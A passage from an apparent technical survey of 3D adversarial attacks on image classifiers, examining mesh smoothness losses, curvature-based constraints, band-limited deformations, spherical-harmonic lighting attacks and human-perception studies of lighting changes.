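where $a$ is the height of the crests and $\lambda$ the distance between them. The steepest slope is $2\pi a/\lambda$. With a height of 0.002, the sheet tilts by at most 0.7 degrees if the crests are 1 apart, and by up to 32 degrees if they are 0.02 apart. On a mug of radius 5 cm, both ripples are a tenth of a millimetre high, one with crests 5 cm apart and the other with crests 1 mm apart.

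Both ripples have the same largest distance from the original sheet, 0.002, and the same average squared distance, 0.000002. Under a lamp at 45 degrees, the long ripple changes the brightness of a matt sheet by about 1%. The fine ripple darkens the slopes facing away from the lamp by up to 69% and brightens the slopes facing it by up to 38%. Someone holding the mug would probably see fine lines. From far enough away, or in a photograph whose pixels each cover several millimetres, the lines would blur together and the surface would look about 8% darker.

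Attackers who want to avoid such ripples add loss terms that penalize roughness. Some compare the altered surface with the original, and others score the altered surface alone. Papers often use the same name for both kinds.

### How evenly the vertices move

The penalty that Xiao and colleagues put on neighbouring vertices that move differently is a Laplacian loss. If $\Delta v_i$ is the displacement of vertex $i$ and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of vertices joined to it by an edge, the loss is

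$$\sum_i \sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}(i)} \|\Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\|_2^2$$

They adapted it from a smoothing term for images, because moving vertices freely can tangle the mesh.

The loss depends on the slope of the displacement. The displacements of two neighbours a distance $h$ apart differ by about $h$ times the slope, so the squared difference is proportional to $h^2$. The number of neighbouring pairs grows as $1/h^2$, so the total hardly depends on how fine the mesh is. The fine ripple is 50 times as steep as the long one, so its loss is 2,500 times as large.

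The loss is also higher for a spike than for a swelling, which is not true of the Chamfer distance. Pulling out one vertex with six neighbours by 0.2 gives a loss of $12\times0.2^2 = 0.48$, since the sum counts each pair twice. Enlarging a sphere of radius 1 by 1% gives a loss of about 0.009.

Xiao and colleagues report this loss as the "average distance" of their altered shapes, but it is zero whenever all the vertices shift together, even if the whole car moves by a metre. If a designer modelled the wheels as separate pieces, with no edges joining them to the body, an attacker could also move a wheel away from the car without increasing the loss. The loss does increase when vertices slide about within a flat panel, although the panel's shape stays exactly the same.

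### Scoring the altered surface alone

To 3D-print the result of a point-cloud attack, the attacker has to reconstruct a surface from the altered points, because the printer needs a mesh. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that small perturbations in the point cloud become heavy noise in the reconstructed mesh. For two earlier attacks, including the one by Wen and colleagues, the success rate fell from 100% to under 10% in most cases when the classifier received points sampled from the reconstructed surface.

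Mesh Attack moves the vertices of the original mesh, so it doesn't need to reconstruct one. It samples points from the triangles and writes each point as a weighted average of its triangle's three corners. This lets the program calculate how moving each vertex would change the classifier's error on the points.

With only a Chamfer penalty, the altered meshes intersected themselves and sometimes had vertices well away from the surface. Zhang and colleagues object partly because such meshes cause fatal errors in printing, and partly because statistical outlier removal, a filter that deletes points unusually far from their neighbours, easily removes the stray points. They also expect smoother shapes to look more natural to people. Only the last reason concerns human vision, and a term that helps with printing or filtering may do little to make a shape look natural.

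They added two terms. One is a Laplacian loss on the positions of the vertices instead of their displacements:

$$\delta_i = v'_i - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}(i)} v'_k, \qquad L_{lap} = \sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2^2$$

Here $v'_i$ is the altered position of vertex $i$, and $\delta_i$ is its offset from the centre of its neighbours. A vertex in the middle of an evenly divided flat panel scores zero. But the formula does not use the original mesh, so a vertex on a sphere, an edge or a corner gets a nonzero score even if the attacker has not moved it.

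The original shape therefore does not have the smallest penalty. Mesh Attack used meshes of 2,000 triangles, which on a sphere of radius 1 have edges about 0.12 long. Each of the roughly 1,000 vertices then lies about 0.007 above the centre of its neighbours, and the Laplacian loss is about 0.053. Shrinking the sphere lowers this loss and raises the Chamfer distance. With the weights Zhang and colleagues chose (1 for Chamfer, 0.5 for the Laplacian term) and ignoring sampling error, the weighted sum is smallest for a sphere about 1.3% smaller than the original. Nobody would notice that change, but the Laplacian term also rounds off sharp corners, which people may well notice.

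The loss also depends on the mesh. Halving the edge lengths divides each offset by about four, and so each squared offset by about sixteen. It also quadruples the number of vertices, so the loss for the same sphere falls to about a quarter. Values of this loss from papers that use different meshes are therefore not comparable.

Zhang and colleagues call their other term an edge length loss, although it contains no lengths:

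$$L_{edge} = \sum_{e} (\cos\theta_e + 1)^2$$

The angle $\theta_e$ is the angle between the two triangles that share edge $e$. A flat joint has an angle of 180 degrees and scores 0, and the edge of a cube has an angle of 90 degrees and scores 1. This makes the term a relative of normal consistency between adjacent faces, which is usually written as the average over all pairs of adjacent faces of

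$$1 - \cos(n_i, n_j)$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the normals of the two faces.

Both formulas penalise a cube's edges, even though they are part of its true shape. An attacker can lower the score by moving the row of vertices along an edge inward until it lies level with the rows on either side, which replaces one right-angled bend with two 45-degree bends. The total for that edge falls from 1 to 0.59 under normal consistency and from 1 to 0.17 under the formula in Mesh Attack. Stretching the cube into a brick adds no penalty because every angle stays the same.

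A finer mesh also lowers the penalty for a ripple, because it spreads each bend over more faces. If the fine ripple's crests run along rows of triangles 0.002 wide, two neighbouring faces at a crest differ in direction by about 23 degrees and add 0.077 to the penalty. With triangles half as wide, they differ by about 11 degrees and add 0.019, although the surface and its shading are almost the same.

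Mesh Attack also has a per-vertex limit of 0.1, or 5 mm on the mug. In a mesh with edges 0.12 long, pushing a single vertex out by 0.1 tilts the surrounding triangles by about 44 degrees. The limit allows spikes of that size, so only the smoothness terms discourage them. Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, judge these terms insufficient. They describe severe deformations and spurs in Mesh Attack's results, with some surfaces still passing through themselves. They were presenting a rival attack and did not report a viewer study, but a weak penalty on a coarse mesh could easily cause these defects.

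The same terms also appear in work that has no original shape to stay close to. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tries to hide a real car from an infrared detector with stickers made of aluminium film. The program reshapes a small 3D mesh and uses the outline of its shadow as the outline of a sticker. When the program moved the vertices freely, the mesh grew many peaks, and the shadows became too intricate to cut out.

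To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues move the mesh's vertices in groups and add four penalties: normal consistency between adjacent faces, average edge length, a Laplacian term, and the Chamfer distance between the mesh and a sphere, which is simply an easy shape to work with. Low values of these terms meant that the stickers were easy to make, and each took about 13 minutes. The stickers hid the car in 91.49% of trials, against 0.66% for the bare car. They sat on the doors, roof, bonnet and rear, presumably in plain view of anyone nearby.

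### Comparing normals and edges with the original

Comparing each feature of the altered mesh with the same feature of the original avoids the problem with true edges. *SAGA* (Stolik, Lang and Avidan, 2022) does this in an attack on an autoencoder, a network that compresses a shape and then rebuilds it. In one example, the network rebuilds a slightly deformed sphere as a cube. The attack keeps the list of triangles fixed, so every face, edge and vertex has a known counterpart in the original.

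Their normal term is the average over all $m$ faces of

$$\|n'_i - n_i\|_2^2 = 2(1-\cos\theta_i)$$

where $n_i$ and $n'_i$ are the original and altered normals of face $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. An untouched cube scores zero, and wearing down its edges costs something. This is the closest of the terms to shading, since matt brightness depends on the normal. A face on the steepest part of the fine ripple scores 0.31, and its counterpart on the long ripple scores 0.00016.

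A normal has a direction but no size or position, so the term is zero for changes that keep every face pointing the same way. Doubling the size of a sphere leaves its normals unchanged, and so does making a box 20% longer. Averaging also hides small defects, as it does in the Chamfer distance. On a sphere with mesh edges 0.01 long and about 290,000 faces, the six faces of a needle 0.2 high turn by almost 90 degrees, but the average is only 0.00004. The long ripple, which changes the shading by about 1%, would score about twice as much if it covered the whole surface.

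Stolik and colleagues' edge term averages the squared change in the length of each edge. It detects the stretched box and the enlarged sphere, but not bending without stretching. The lid of a laptop mesh could close to any angle without changing any edge length, and only the normals would show the difference. The steepest edges stretch by 18% on the fine ripples and by less than 0.01% on the long ones.

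Their Laplacian term compares $\delta_i$, the offset of each vertex from the centre of its neighbours, before and after the attack. Subtracting the two offsets gives the same result as applying the formula to the displacements, so the object's own corners cancel out. The term responds to bending, whereas Xiao's loss responds to slope. In the middle of an evenly divided flat panel, a displacement that grows steadily from one side to the other adds nothing to the score, because each vertex moves by the average of its neighbours' displacements. Such a displacement can tilt the panel by several degrees, and only the vertices at the panel's borders add to the score.

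Stolik and colleagues' fourth term detects a shift of the whole object, which the other three miss. It squares each vertex's displacement and divides the result by the area of the triangles around that vertex. Designers usually put small triangles where a shape has fine detail, so moving a vertex in a face's eyelid adds more to the term than moving one in its forehead by the same distance. Together, the four terms therefore detect many changes that any one of them would miss. However, the attack minimises their weighted sum, which can be small even when a term with a low weight is large.

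### Curvature of a point cloud

A point cloud has no faces to compare. Wen and colleagues instead estimate how sharply the surface bends near each point. They find its $k$ nearest neighbours, fit a plane through them to obtain a normal $n_p$, and compute

$$\kappa(p;P) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}_p}\left|\left\langle \frac{q-p}{\|q-p\|_2},\, n_p\right\rangle\right|$$

Each term in the sum is the sine of the angle by which a neighbour lies above or below the plane perpendicular to the normal. On a flat patch $\kappa$ is 0, and on a sphere of radius 1 with neighbours 0.1 away it is 0.05. Wen and colleagues' curvature-consistency loss matches each altered point with its nearest original point and averages the squared difference between their values of $\kappa$ over the cloud. It therefore penalises changes in $\kappa$, whereas related terms in surface reconstruction minimise $\kappa$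 itself, which would flatten a sharp object.

They added this term because a shape can have visible spikes even when its Chamfer or Hausdorff distance from the original is small. To support the claim that people are sensitive to spikes, they cite an experiment in which visitors to an art gallery preferred gently curved shapes to sharply pointed ones. The experiment measured taste, so it is weak evidence about whether someone would notice a small spike on a familiar object.

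Two shortcuts limit what $\kappa$ measures. Because of the absolute value, the top of a shallow bump has the same $\kappa$ as the bottom of an equally shallow dent. To save time, Wen and colleagues also use the original point's normal for the altered point, so $\kappa$ partly measures tilt. If a flat patch turns by 32 degrees without bending, its $\kappa$ rises from 0 to about 0.34. On the sphere, the neighbours already lie below the plane, so a tilt of up to about 3 degrees raises those on one side by as much as it lowers those on the other. This leaves $\kappa$ almost unchanged, although the same tilt would raise it on a flat patch.

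The spacing of the points matters more than either shortcut. With 1,024 points about 0.1 apart on a sphere of radius 1, five crests of the fine ripple fit between neighbouring points. The ripple makes these neighbours differ in height by at most 0.004, a tilt of about 2 degrees, but the surface between them tilts by up to 32 degrees, so no formula applied to the points can recover the ripple.

### The theorem about Gaussian curvature

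Miao and colleagues claim a mathematical guarantee that a small change in Gaussian curvature keeps the altered object's geometry close to the original's, and so keeps the object natural. Such a guarantee is stronger than a penalty that only seems sensible.

A surface at any point has a direction in which it bends most and one in which it bends least, and the Gaussian curvature $K$ is the product of the two amounts of bending. A sphere of radius $R$ has $K = 1/R^2$. A cylinder has $K = 0$, because it does not bend along its length. On a mesh, Miao and colleagues compute the curvature at vertex $v$ from the angles $\theta_i$ of the triangles that meet there:

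$$K(v) = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i\theta_i}{A(v)}$$

where $A(v)$ is the area of a small region around the vertex. On a flat sheet the angles add up to 360 degrees and $K$ is zero. At the corner of a cube they add up to 270 degrees, so $K$ is positive. The loss is the average squared difference between $K$ at each altered vertex and $K$ at the same vertex of the original.

The guarantee rests on a definition. Let $\varphi$ be a smooth one-to-one map, with a smooth inverse, from a surface $S$ to another surface $\tilde S$. Miao and colleagues call $\varphi$ $\epsilon$-isometric if there is a constant $n$ such that every local curve $C$ of length $s(C)$ satisfies

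$$(1-n\epsilon)\,s(C) < s(\varphi(C)) < (1+n\epsilon)\,s(C)$$

Their theorem states that if $|K(v)-K(\varphi(v))| < \epsilon$ at every point, the two surfaces are $\epsilon$-isometric.

We can test this on a flat sheet stretched to twice its size in both directions. The curvature is zero before and after, so the condition holds for every positive $\epsilon$. Every curve on the sheet doubles in length, so the conclusion requires $2 < 1+n\epsilon$, or $n > 1/\epsilon$.

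Whether the theorem is true depends on what "constant" means. If $n$ has to stay the same as $\epsilon$ shrinks, no value works and the theorem is false. If $n$ may depend on $\epsilon$ and the two surfaces, then $n = 2/\epsilon$ works and the theorem is trivially true. On this second reading, a sheet stretched a hundredfold is $\epsilon$-isometric to the original for every $\epsilon$, and so are any two closed surfaces related by a smooth map of this kind, such as a sphere and a pear. On either reading, the theorem gives an auditor no reason to expect that a small curvature loss means nearly unchanged lengths.

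The proof in the appendix of *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* assumes part of what the theorem was meant to prove. It describes each surface by polar coordinates around a centre point, with $\rho$ the distance along the surface and $\theta$ the direction, and compares lengths on the two surfaces at the same $\rho$ and $\theta$. This assumes that $\varphi$ preserves distance from the centre, but on the stretched sheet it moves a point 1 cm from the centre to 2 cm away. The quantity that replaces $n$ at the end of the proof is also not constant, because it varies with the radius and the curve.

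A weaker result holds for two small patches, each with constant curvature, whose curvatures differ by less than $\epsilon$. If we match their points by distance and direction from the centre, the lengths of circles of radius $\rho$ differ by a fraction of at most about $\rho^2\epsilon/6$. For a patch of radius 0.5 on a flat sheet and one on a sphere of radius 1, this bound is about 4%. So some map between the patches nearly preserves length, but the attacker's map may be a different one.

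Even an exact isometry would not guarantee that the object looks the same. Rolling a newspaper into a tube preserves the length of every line on the page, and its Gaussian curvature stays zero. The ripple with which this section began works in the same way, since it bends the sheet in only one direction, like corrugated iron. Its Gaussian curvature is zero everywhere, for crests 1 apart or 0.02 apart. The differences between the terms are easiest to see on a sheet one unit square with a fine, even mesh:

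| Measure | Ripple, crests 1 apart | Ripple, crests 0.02 apart | Sheet doubled in size | Sheet shifted by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest displacement | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.1 |
| Xiao's Laplacian loss | 0.00027 | 0.68 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Normals, altered against original (mean) | 0.00008 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian curvature, altered against original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Besides Gaussian curvature, Miao and colleagues use a Laplacian term and an edge term to stop the mesh from passing through itself, and these would discourage the fine ripple. Their tests suggest that the curvature term is useful too, since their objects became more irregular when they lowered its weight. Pushing a single vertex out of a flat panel reduces the sum of the angles around it, so the term responds to isolated bumps. They also tried mean curvature, which averages the two amounts of bending instead of multiplying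 them and so responds to corrugation. They report that Gaussian curvature guaranteed smooth, natural results and mean curvature did not, but they support this with pictures, not viewers' judgements.

The paper's abstract describes the choice of Gaussian curvature as "guaranteed by a theoretical analysis", while the abstract in the conference listing has "under a theoretical analysis". The softer wording is more accurate. There seems to be no published comment on the theorem, so readers who accept the guarantee may not know that a flat sheet refutes it.

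### Limiting the frequency of a deformation

Instead of penalising roughness, an attacker can choose displacements that cannot be rough. The tool for this is the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which measures how a quantity at a point of a surface differs from its average nearby. Its eigenfunctions are patterns on the surface, comparable to the shapes in which a drum skin vibrates, and they run from broad swells to fine ripples. If the columns of a matrix $\Phi$ hold the first $k$ patterns, the attacker sets

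$$X' = X + \Phi\alpha$$

where $X$ holds the original vertex positions, and adjusts only $\alpha$, a table of $3k$ numbers. This is called a band-limited perturbation.

*Generating Band-Limited Adversarial Surfaces Using Neural Networks*, an undergraduate thesis by Ben-Shlomo and Men (2021), explains the method through a 2020 attack by Mariani and colleagues. That attack requires the displacement, not the altered shape, to be smooth, because smoothing the shape would erase details such as a cube's edges or a face's wrinkles. Choosing $k$ involves a trade-off, since at low values the attack in their illustration fails to fool the classifier. Ben-Shlomo and Men also trained a network to produce displacements without any such restriction and judged the results unnatural.

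Band-limiting guarantees a limit on tilt, provided that the attacker also limits how far each point moves. On a sphere of radius 1, the first 25 patterns have crests at least about 1.6 apart. An attacker who combines them to move each point straight in or out by at most 0.002 can tilt the surface by at most about half a degree. To reproduce the 32-degree ripple within the same limit, the attacker would need almost 100,000 patterns.

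Without a limit on distance, the guarantee no longer holds. The first pattern is constant over the whole surface, so it moves the entire object, and the next few can bend or stretch it a great deal. Mariani's attack therefore also penalises changes in the distances between neighbouring points, which discourages stretching of the skin but still lets limbs swing. Stolik and colleagues also alter only low frequencies, and they still add their four comparisons with the original.

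In *Universal Spectral Adversarial Attacks for Deformable Shapes*, Rampini, Pestarini and colleagues (2021) limit the change more indirectly. They look for one change that fools a classifier on many shapes, such as a set of 3D animals in different poses. Each shape has a list of eigenvalues, numbers that correspond to the pitches of a drum of that shape. The attack multiplies every shape's list by the same factors and looks for smooth deformations, usually built from 20 patterns, that produce the new lists.

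Rampini and colleagues argue that matching the eigenvalues implicitly keeps the deformation small, citing a theorem that eigenvalues change continuously with the geometry of a surface. But the theorem implies only that a small change of shape causes a small change of eigenvalues, so a large change of shape may also leave the eigenvalues nearly the same. For example, eigenvalues do not change when a surface bends without stretching, which is why they chose eigenvalues to compare animals in different poses. Their objective also has no penalty on the factors that change the eigenvalues. It measures only how well the deformed shapes match the new eigenvalues, so it does not penalize a large deformation that matches them perfectly.

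One of their figures illustrates the gap. They gave the altered eigenvalues of an animal to an earlier shape-recovery method, which returned a shape that matched the eigenvalues but had the wrong deformation. Their own method recovered the right shape almost exactly because it searched only among smooth deformations of the original. In the correct result, the animal's foreleg has visibly moved.

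## Limiting changes of light

Liu and colleagues limited changes of light by building the light from smooth patterns on an imaginary sphere around the object, much as band-limited attacks build a deformation from smooth patterns. Each pattern has a weight that the attacker may change only a little. Whether people notice the result depends on how the weights affect what they see and on how well people judge light.

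### Describing the light

Five numbers describe a single distant lamp: two angles for its direction and three strengths, for red, green and blue. Each is easy to picture, so a limit could be a change of no more than 5 degrees in direction and 3% in strength. A lamp close to the object also needs a distance, because its light weakens with the square of the distance. Moving it from 1 m to 90 cm away makes the surface under it about 23% brighter.

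Most places have several lamps, windows and pale walls that reflect light. Spherical harmonics describe all of these at once, provided they are far away. The light arriving from direction $\omega$ is

$$u(\omega) \approx \sum_{l=0}^{6}\sum_{m=-l}^{l} U_{l,m}\,Y_l^m(\omega)$$

where each $Y_l^m$ is a fixed pattern on the sphere and each $U_{l,m}$ is the weight that the attacker adjusts. The patterns come in bands numbered by $l$. Band 0 is the same in every direction, the patterns of band 1 are bright on one side and dark on the other, and later bands vary faster. Band $l$ has $2l+1$ patterns, so bands 0 to 6 have 49.

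A sky model allows far less freedom. The Preetham model, fitted to atmospheric data, has three parameters: two angles that give the sun's position, and the turbidity, or haziness, of the air. Liu and colleagues use a version that converts these parameters into the 49 lighting coefficients. A polynomial with 112 fitted constants gives each coefficient from the sun's height and the turbidity, and a rotation then accounts for the sun's compass bearing. The attacker includes the derivative of this conversion in the chain rule and adjusts only the sun's position and the haze.

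### The attacks on light by Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues let the attacker change 49 lighting coefficients for each of three colour channels, 147 in total, starting from light measured in a real place. The target was ResNet-101, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Under the original light, it scored the T-shirt mentioned earlier 86% for "T-shirt". Under the adversarial light, "miniskirt" ranked first at 28% and "T-shirt" a close second at 21%.

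One experiment limited the change in each lighting coefficient to 0.1 and measured how many of 10,000 lights fooled the classifier. Adversarial lights succeeded more often than random ones. This suggests that the attack finds weaknesses that random changes would usually miss, but the adversarial changes may also have been larger under the same limit. If random changes are drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, their average size is only 0.05, while an attacker can push every useful coefficient to the limit.

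The adversarial lights also worked on classifiers and viewpoints that the attack had not used. Liu and colleagues tested 5,000 adversarial examples on other classifiers, and the lighting changes succeeded between 43.5% of the time (DenseNet) and 81.2% (AlexNet). The shape changes did slightly worse on every network. The gap between lighting and shape was much wider for new viewpoints. After an attack on a single view, the light fooled the classifier in 29.4% of unseen views and the altered shape in 0.6%. After an attack on five views, the figures were 64.2% and 3.6%. A change of light affects the shading all over an object. This probably explains why it works from so many angles, but it also means that an observer will see the change from all of them.

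Liu and colleagues also found adversarial skylights, but these were harder to produce, which they attribute to the skylight model's small number of parameters. Because the lighting is restricted to these parameters, every result is a sky that could occur, within the accuracy of the model. The result can still differ greatly from the original, since the sun may move from the horizon to directly overhead.

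Their training experiment limited the lights differently. The attack changed the lighting coefficients in steps of 0.05 and stopped when it fooled the network or after 30 steps, to avoid extremes such as turning the lights off. The random lights in the same experiment changed each coefficient by up to 0.5, five times the limit in the other comparison. Early in training, small changes of light fooled the network. Later, the attack needed dramatic changes or failed within its 30 steps. The size of an adversarial change of light therefore depends on how robust the classifier is, so the same attack may be hard to see against one classifier and obvious against another.

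### What a limit of 0.1 allows

The effect of a coefficient on a picture depends on its band. A matt patch collects light from half of the sphere around it, which averages out fine patterns. Let us scale brightness so that a white surface under even light of strength 1 has brightness 1. The shading formula that Liu and colleagues use then becomes

$$R(n) = \rho\sum_{l,m} a_l\,U_{l,m}\,Y_l^m(n)$$

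where $n$ is the surface normal, $\rho$ the share of light that the surface reflects, and $a_l$ the share of band $l$ that survives the averaging. Multiplying 0.1 by $a_l$ and by the largest value of any pattern in the band gives the most that one coefficient can change the brightness of a white patch:

| Band | Coefficients per colour | Size of $a_l$ | Largest change in brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
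| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/4 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 1/24 | 0.0035 |
| 5 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | 1/64 | 0.0016 |

The limit treats all 49 coefficients alike, but 18 of them have no effect on a matt object and another 22 have almost none. A change in band 3 would be invisible on a plaster bust but might be obvious on a chrome kettle beside it, because a mirror-like surface does not average light over many directions as a matt one does.

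The nine coefficients of the first three bands account for nearly all of the lighting's effect on brightness. If all nine change by 0.1 in the combination that affects a patch most, the patch's brightness can change by about 0.11. That is more than a fifth of the brightness of a patch that started at 0.5.

The limit also depends on which way the scene faces. Suppose each of the three coefficients in band 1 rises by 0.1, which the limit allows. Turning the object, the camera and the light together leaves the picture unchanged but mixes the coefficients within each band. Some rotations put the whole change into one coefficient, which then rises by 0.173 and breaks the limit. A limit on the L-2 size of the change within each band would avoid this problem, because rotation doesn't alter that size.

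An L-2 limit on all 49 coefficients would still give a useless coefficient in band 5 as much weight as a powerful one in band 1. Weighting each band by its effect on the shading corrects this:

$$D^2 = \frac{1}{4\pi}\sum_l a_l^2\sum_m (\Delta U_{l,m})^2$$

$D^2$ is the average squared change in brightness over a white matte ball, and it does not depend on the scene's orientation. If all 49 lighting coefficients change by 0.1, $D$ is 0.046, and the first nine account for over 99% of $D^2$. Like the renderer, this measure ignores cast shadows and shiny surfaces.

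The limit is also absolute, but how visible a change in brightness is depends mostly on its size relative to the original brightness. Raising the constant coefficient by 0.1 brightens uniform light of strength 1 by 2.8%, but uniform light of strength 0.2 by 14%.

A small change of coefficients can also produce a physically impossible light. Lowering the coefficient of the pattern that peaks overhead by 0.1, in each band that affects a matt object, reduces the light arriving from above by about 0.33. If less than that was arriving, the new light is negative in that direction, which a renderer can calculate with but no lamp can produce.

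The limit, however, allows a lamp to move very little. If a single distant lamp is level with the object and gives a white surface facing it a brightness of 1, swinging the lamp sideways by about half a degree changes a coefficient in band 6 by 0.1, which already reaches the limit. Even if we count only the nine coefficients that matter, a swing of about 2 degrees reaches it. Experiments are needed to find out whether people would notice such a swing.

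### Plausible light and unnoticed changes

Liu and colleagues argue that spherical harmonics prevent unrealistic lighting by themselves, because natural light consists mostly of broad patterns and harmonics up to band 6 cannot represent fine ones. They cite a result that the lowest bands reproduce the shading of matt objects to within about 1%, which fits the small effect of bands 4 and 6 in the table. This gives a reason to expect the light to look natural, but does not show whether anyone would notice that it had changed.

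Xiao and colleagues object that the change is visible, and also that manipulating light is less realistic in open environments. An attacker cannot move the sun but could wait for the right time of day. The skylight results are therefore better evidence that a classifier may fail by accident on an ordinary afternoon than that an attacker could make it fail.

Other early work suggests that attacks on light need large changes. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017) compares changes to pixels with changes to the physical parameters of a scene. Pixel attacks succeeded nearly every time and scored at most 0.01 on a measure of perceptibility. Attacks on physical parameters succeeded less often, and the successful ones often scored much higher. The paper's explanation is that light and material are properties of the whole scene or object, so adjusting one number changes many pixels together,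 whereas local changes fool networks more easily. The high scores are weaker evidence of what viewers would notice, since measures of pixel change tend to exaggerate changes of light.

Implausible lighting can also go unnoticed. For example, experiments suggest that people often don't notice when one object is lit from the left and the others from the right, which is physically implausible if the sun is the only light source.

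### How well people judge the direction of light

In *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes* (MIT memo, 2001; journal version, 2005), Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha showed people pictures of 4, 9 or 12 identical cubes. In half of the pictures, one cube was lit from a direction at right angles to the light on the others. When all the cubes faced the same way, people detected the odd one about 90% of the time after 0.12 seconds, however many cubes there were.

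Ostrovsky and colleagues then turned each cube at random, so that the odd cube differed only in its light. Accuracy now averaged 65% at best, compared with 50% for guessing. It fell as the number of cubes rose, and people did poorly even with unlimited time. People seem to have succeeded earlier by matching flat patterns. Turning the cubes did not make every search hard, since people could still quickly find a cube that differed in shape, or in the colour or strength of its light.

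The researchers repeated the test with photographs of real scenes, in which they had digitally changed the direction of light on some part by about 90 degrees on average. People saw an altered and an unaltered picture, one after the other, and chose the inconsistent one. With one second per picture they did no better than guessing, and with five seconds they were right 70% of the time. In a preliminary test, other people had to pick out the "doctored" pictures without knowing that the light mattered, and they did no better than guessing even after five seconds. The memo does not state how many people took part in these tests, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

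The result can reverse for familiar objects. People took only about 0.3 seconds to spot an inconsistently lit face, and nearly twice as long when the face was upside down. Ostrovsky and colleagues suggest that with familiar objects, the task becomes noticing something new. A guard who passes the same machine every day might have a similar advantage over a visitor, though the study did not test this.

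In *Measuring the perception of light inconsistencies*, Lopez-Moreno, Sundstedt and colleagues (2010) looked for the angle at which people begin to notice that one object is lit from a different direction than the others. In each of their 60 pictures, seven of eight abstract objects had the same main light, and the light on the eighth came from a direction 0 to 90 degrees away, in steps of 10. The 55 participants had to pick the odd object. They had no time limit and took about 15 seconds on average.

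When the light directions differed by up to 20 degrees, participants picked out the differently lit object about as often as they would by guessing (12.5%). When both lights were in front, this was still true at 30 degrees. When both were behind, participants did better than chance at 20 degrees, probably because more of each object was in shadow. Shiny objects were slightly harder than matt ones. The 18 participants with an artistic background gave about 15% more correct answers than the others.

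In a second experiment, with 32 people and checkerboard patterns on the objects, finer patterns made the odd light harder to find up to 20 or 30 degrees. Beyond 40 degrees, the pattern made no significant difference. An attacker could therefore hide a modest change of light on a busy surface, but not a large one.

The threshold was higher in photographs of real objects. In one test, 25 people looked for one or two objects that the researchers had pasted in from a photograph with different light. When the light differed by 20 degrees, 28% of them found one, and at 30 degrees 36% did, both below the 40.6% expected from guessing. In the last test, 60 people looked for a single relit object, and the threshold was between 30 and 40 degrees.

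Moving a lamp by these angles can change shading a lot. A patch that faces 60 degrees away from a lamp becomes 53% brighter when the lamp moves 20 degrees towards it. A strong lamp reaches the limit of 0.1 on a coefficient when its direction changes by only half a degree, about a fortieth of that movement. The limit therefore rules out changes of direction that most people in these experiments could not find, even though they were looking for them.

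Twenty degrees may be too large for a general allowance. The threshold is the point at which a group of people starts to do better than guessing, so some individuals may notice smaller changes. The participants also compared objects of different shapes, whereas someone who has the original under its old light can compare the same patch before and after.

Cast shadows are the third reason. Lopez-Moreno and colleagues left out scenes with strong shadows on horizontal surfaces because earlier work had shown that such shadows help people. When a lamp at 45 degrees lights a 10 cm tall object on a table, swinging the lamp 20 degrees around the object moves the tip of its shadow by about 3.5 cm. Liu and colleagues' renderer doesn't draw cast shadows either, so neither the attack's pictures nor the experiment's thresholds account for this clue, which an inspector beside the table would have.

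People may also notice wrong lighting without knowing what they noticed. Lopez-Moreno and colleagues tracked the eyes of five people who looked at the pictures with no task. Attention to an object tended to rise when its lighting was wrong. This is only a hint because the sample is so small, but it contrasts with the results of Ostrovsky's uninstructed viewers, who performed at chance.

### How well people judge the colour of light

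In the studies of direction, only part of the scene was lit differently. A coloured lamp or a relit room changes everything in view, so the observer has to compare the scene with a memory of how it looked before. Pearce, Crichton and colleagues (2014), in *Chromatic Illumination Discrimination Ability Reveals that Human Colour Constancy Is Optimised for Blue Daylight Illuminations*, measured how far the colour of light can shift before people notice.

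Eight people looked into a box lit by adjustable LED lamps. In each trial they saw a target light for two seconds and then two more lights for one second each, with 0.4 seconds of darkness between lights. They had to say which of the two was identical to the target. Each person did 2,880 trials. The overall strength of the light stayed constant, so they could tell the lights apart only by colour.

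Pearce and colleagues measured changes of light on CIELUV, a colour scale designed so that equal distances look about equally different. The just noticeable difference, which is the change that people detected 75% of the time, was 10.7 units towards green, 17.9 towards red, 18.0 towards yellow and 25.7 towards blue. A change towards blue thus had to be about 2.4 times as large as a change towards green to be detected as often. They think human vision evolved this way because bluish daylight is common and greenish light is rare outside forests. A later study, *Color constancy for daylight illumination changes in anomalous trichromats and dichromats* (Aston, Jordan and Hurlbert, 2023), also found that people with normal colour vision are worst at detecting bluer changes.

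The lining of the box also affected accuracy. People chose correctly 76.4% of the time when the box was lined with plain grey card and 68.6% when it was lined with a patchwork of colours. What the box held (fruit, unfamiliar paper shapes or nothing) made no significant difference.

Pearce and colleagues read poor detection of changes in light as a sign of good colour constancy, the ability to see surface colours as stable under changing light. *Determinants of Colour Constancy and the Blue Bias* (Weiss, Witzel and Gegenfurtner, 2017) measured constancy under light of 40 hues and found no relation between constancy and the ability to tell lights apart, apart from a strong bias for blue. This casts doubt on the explanation but not on the thresholds, which are what we need to judge whether people would notice a lamp.

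Suppose the light is even and an attacker uses the full limit of 0.1, raising the constant coefficient for green by that amount and lowering those for red and blue by the same amount. If the three channels are standard screen colours, the light moves about 5 CIELUV units towards green when its strength is 1, which is half the detection threshold. When its strength is 0.2, it moves about 25 units, more than twice the threshold. The same limit on the coefficients therefore allows a change that most people would miss in a bright room but see in a dim one. A limit in CIELUV units would not depend on the light's strength in this way, but a single number would still be too loose for green or too strict for blue.

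The thresholds come from eight young adults. Pearce and colleagues note that these thresholds are much larger than the standard ones for two patches of colour, and attribute this partly to the dark gaps, which made the lights harder to compare than if both had been in view. Someone who can see a relit object next to the same object in ordinary light would probably detect smaller changes.

### Shadows and projected light

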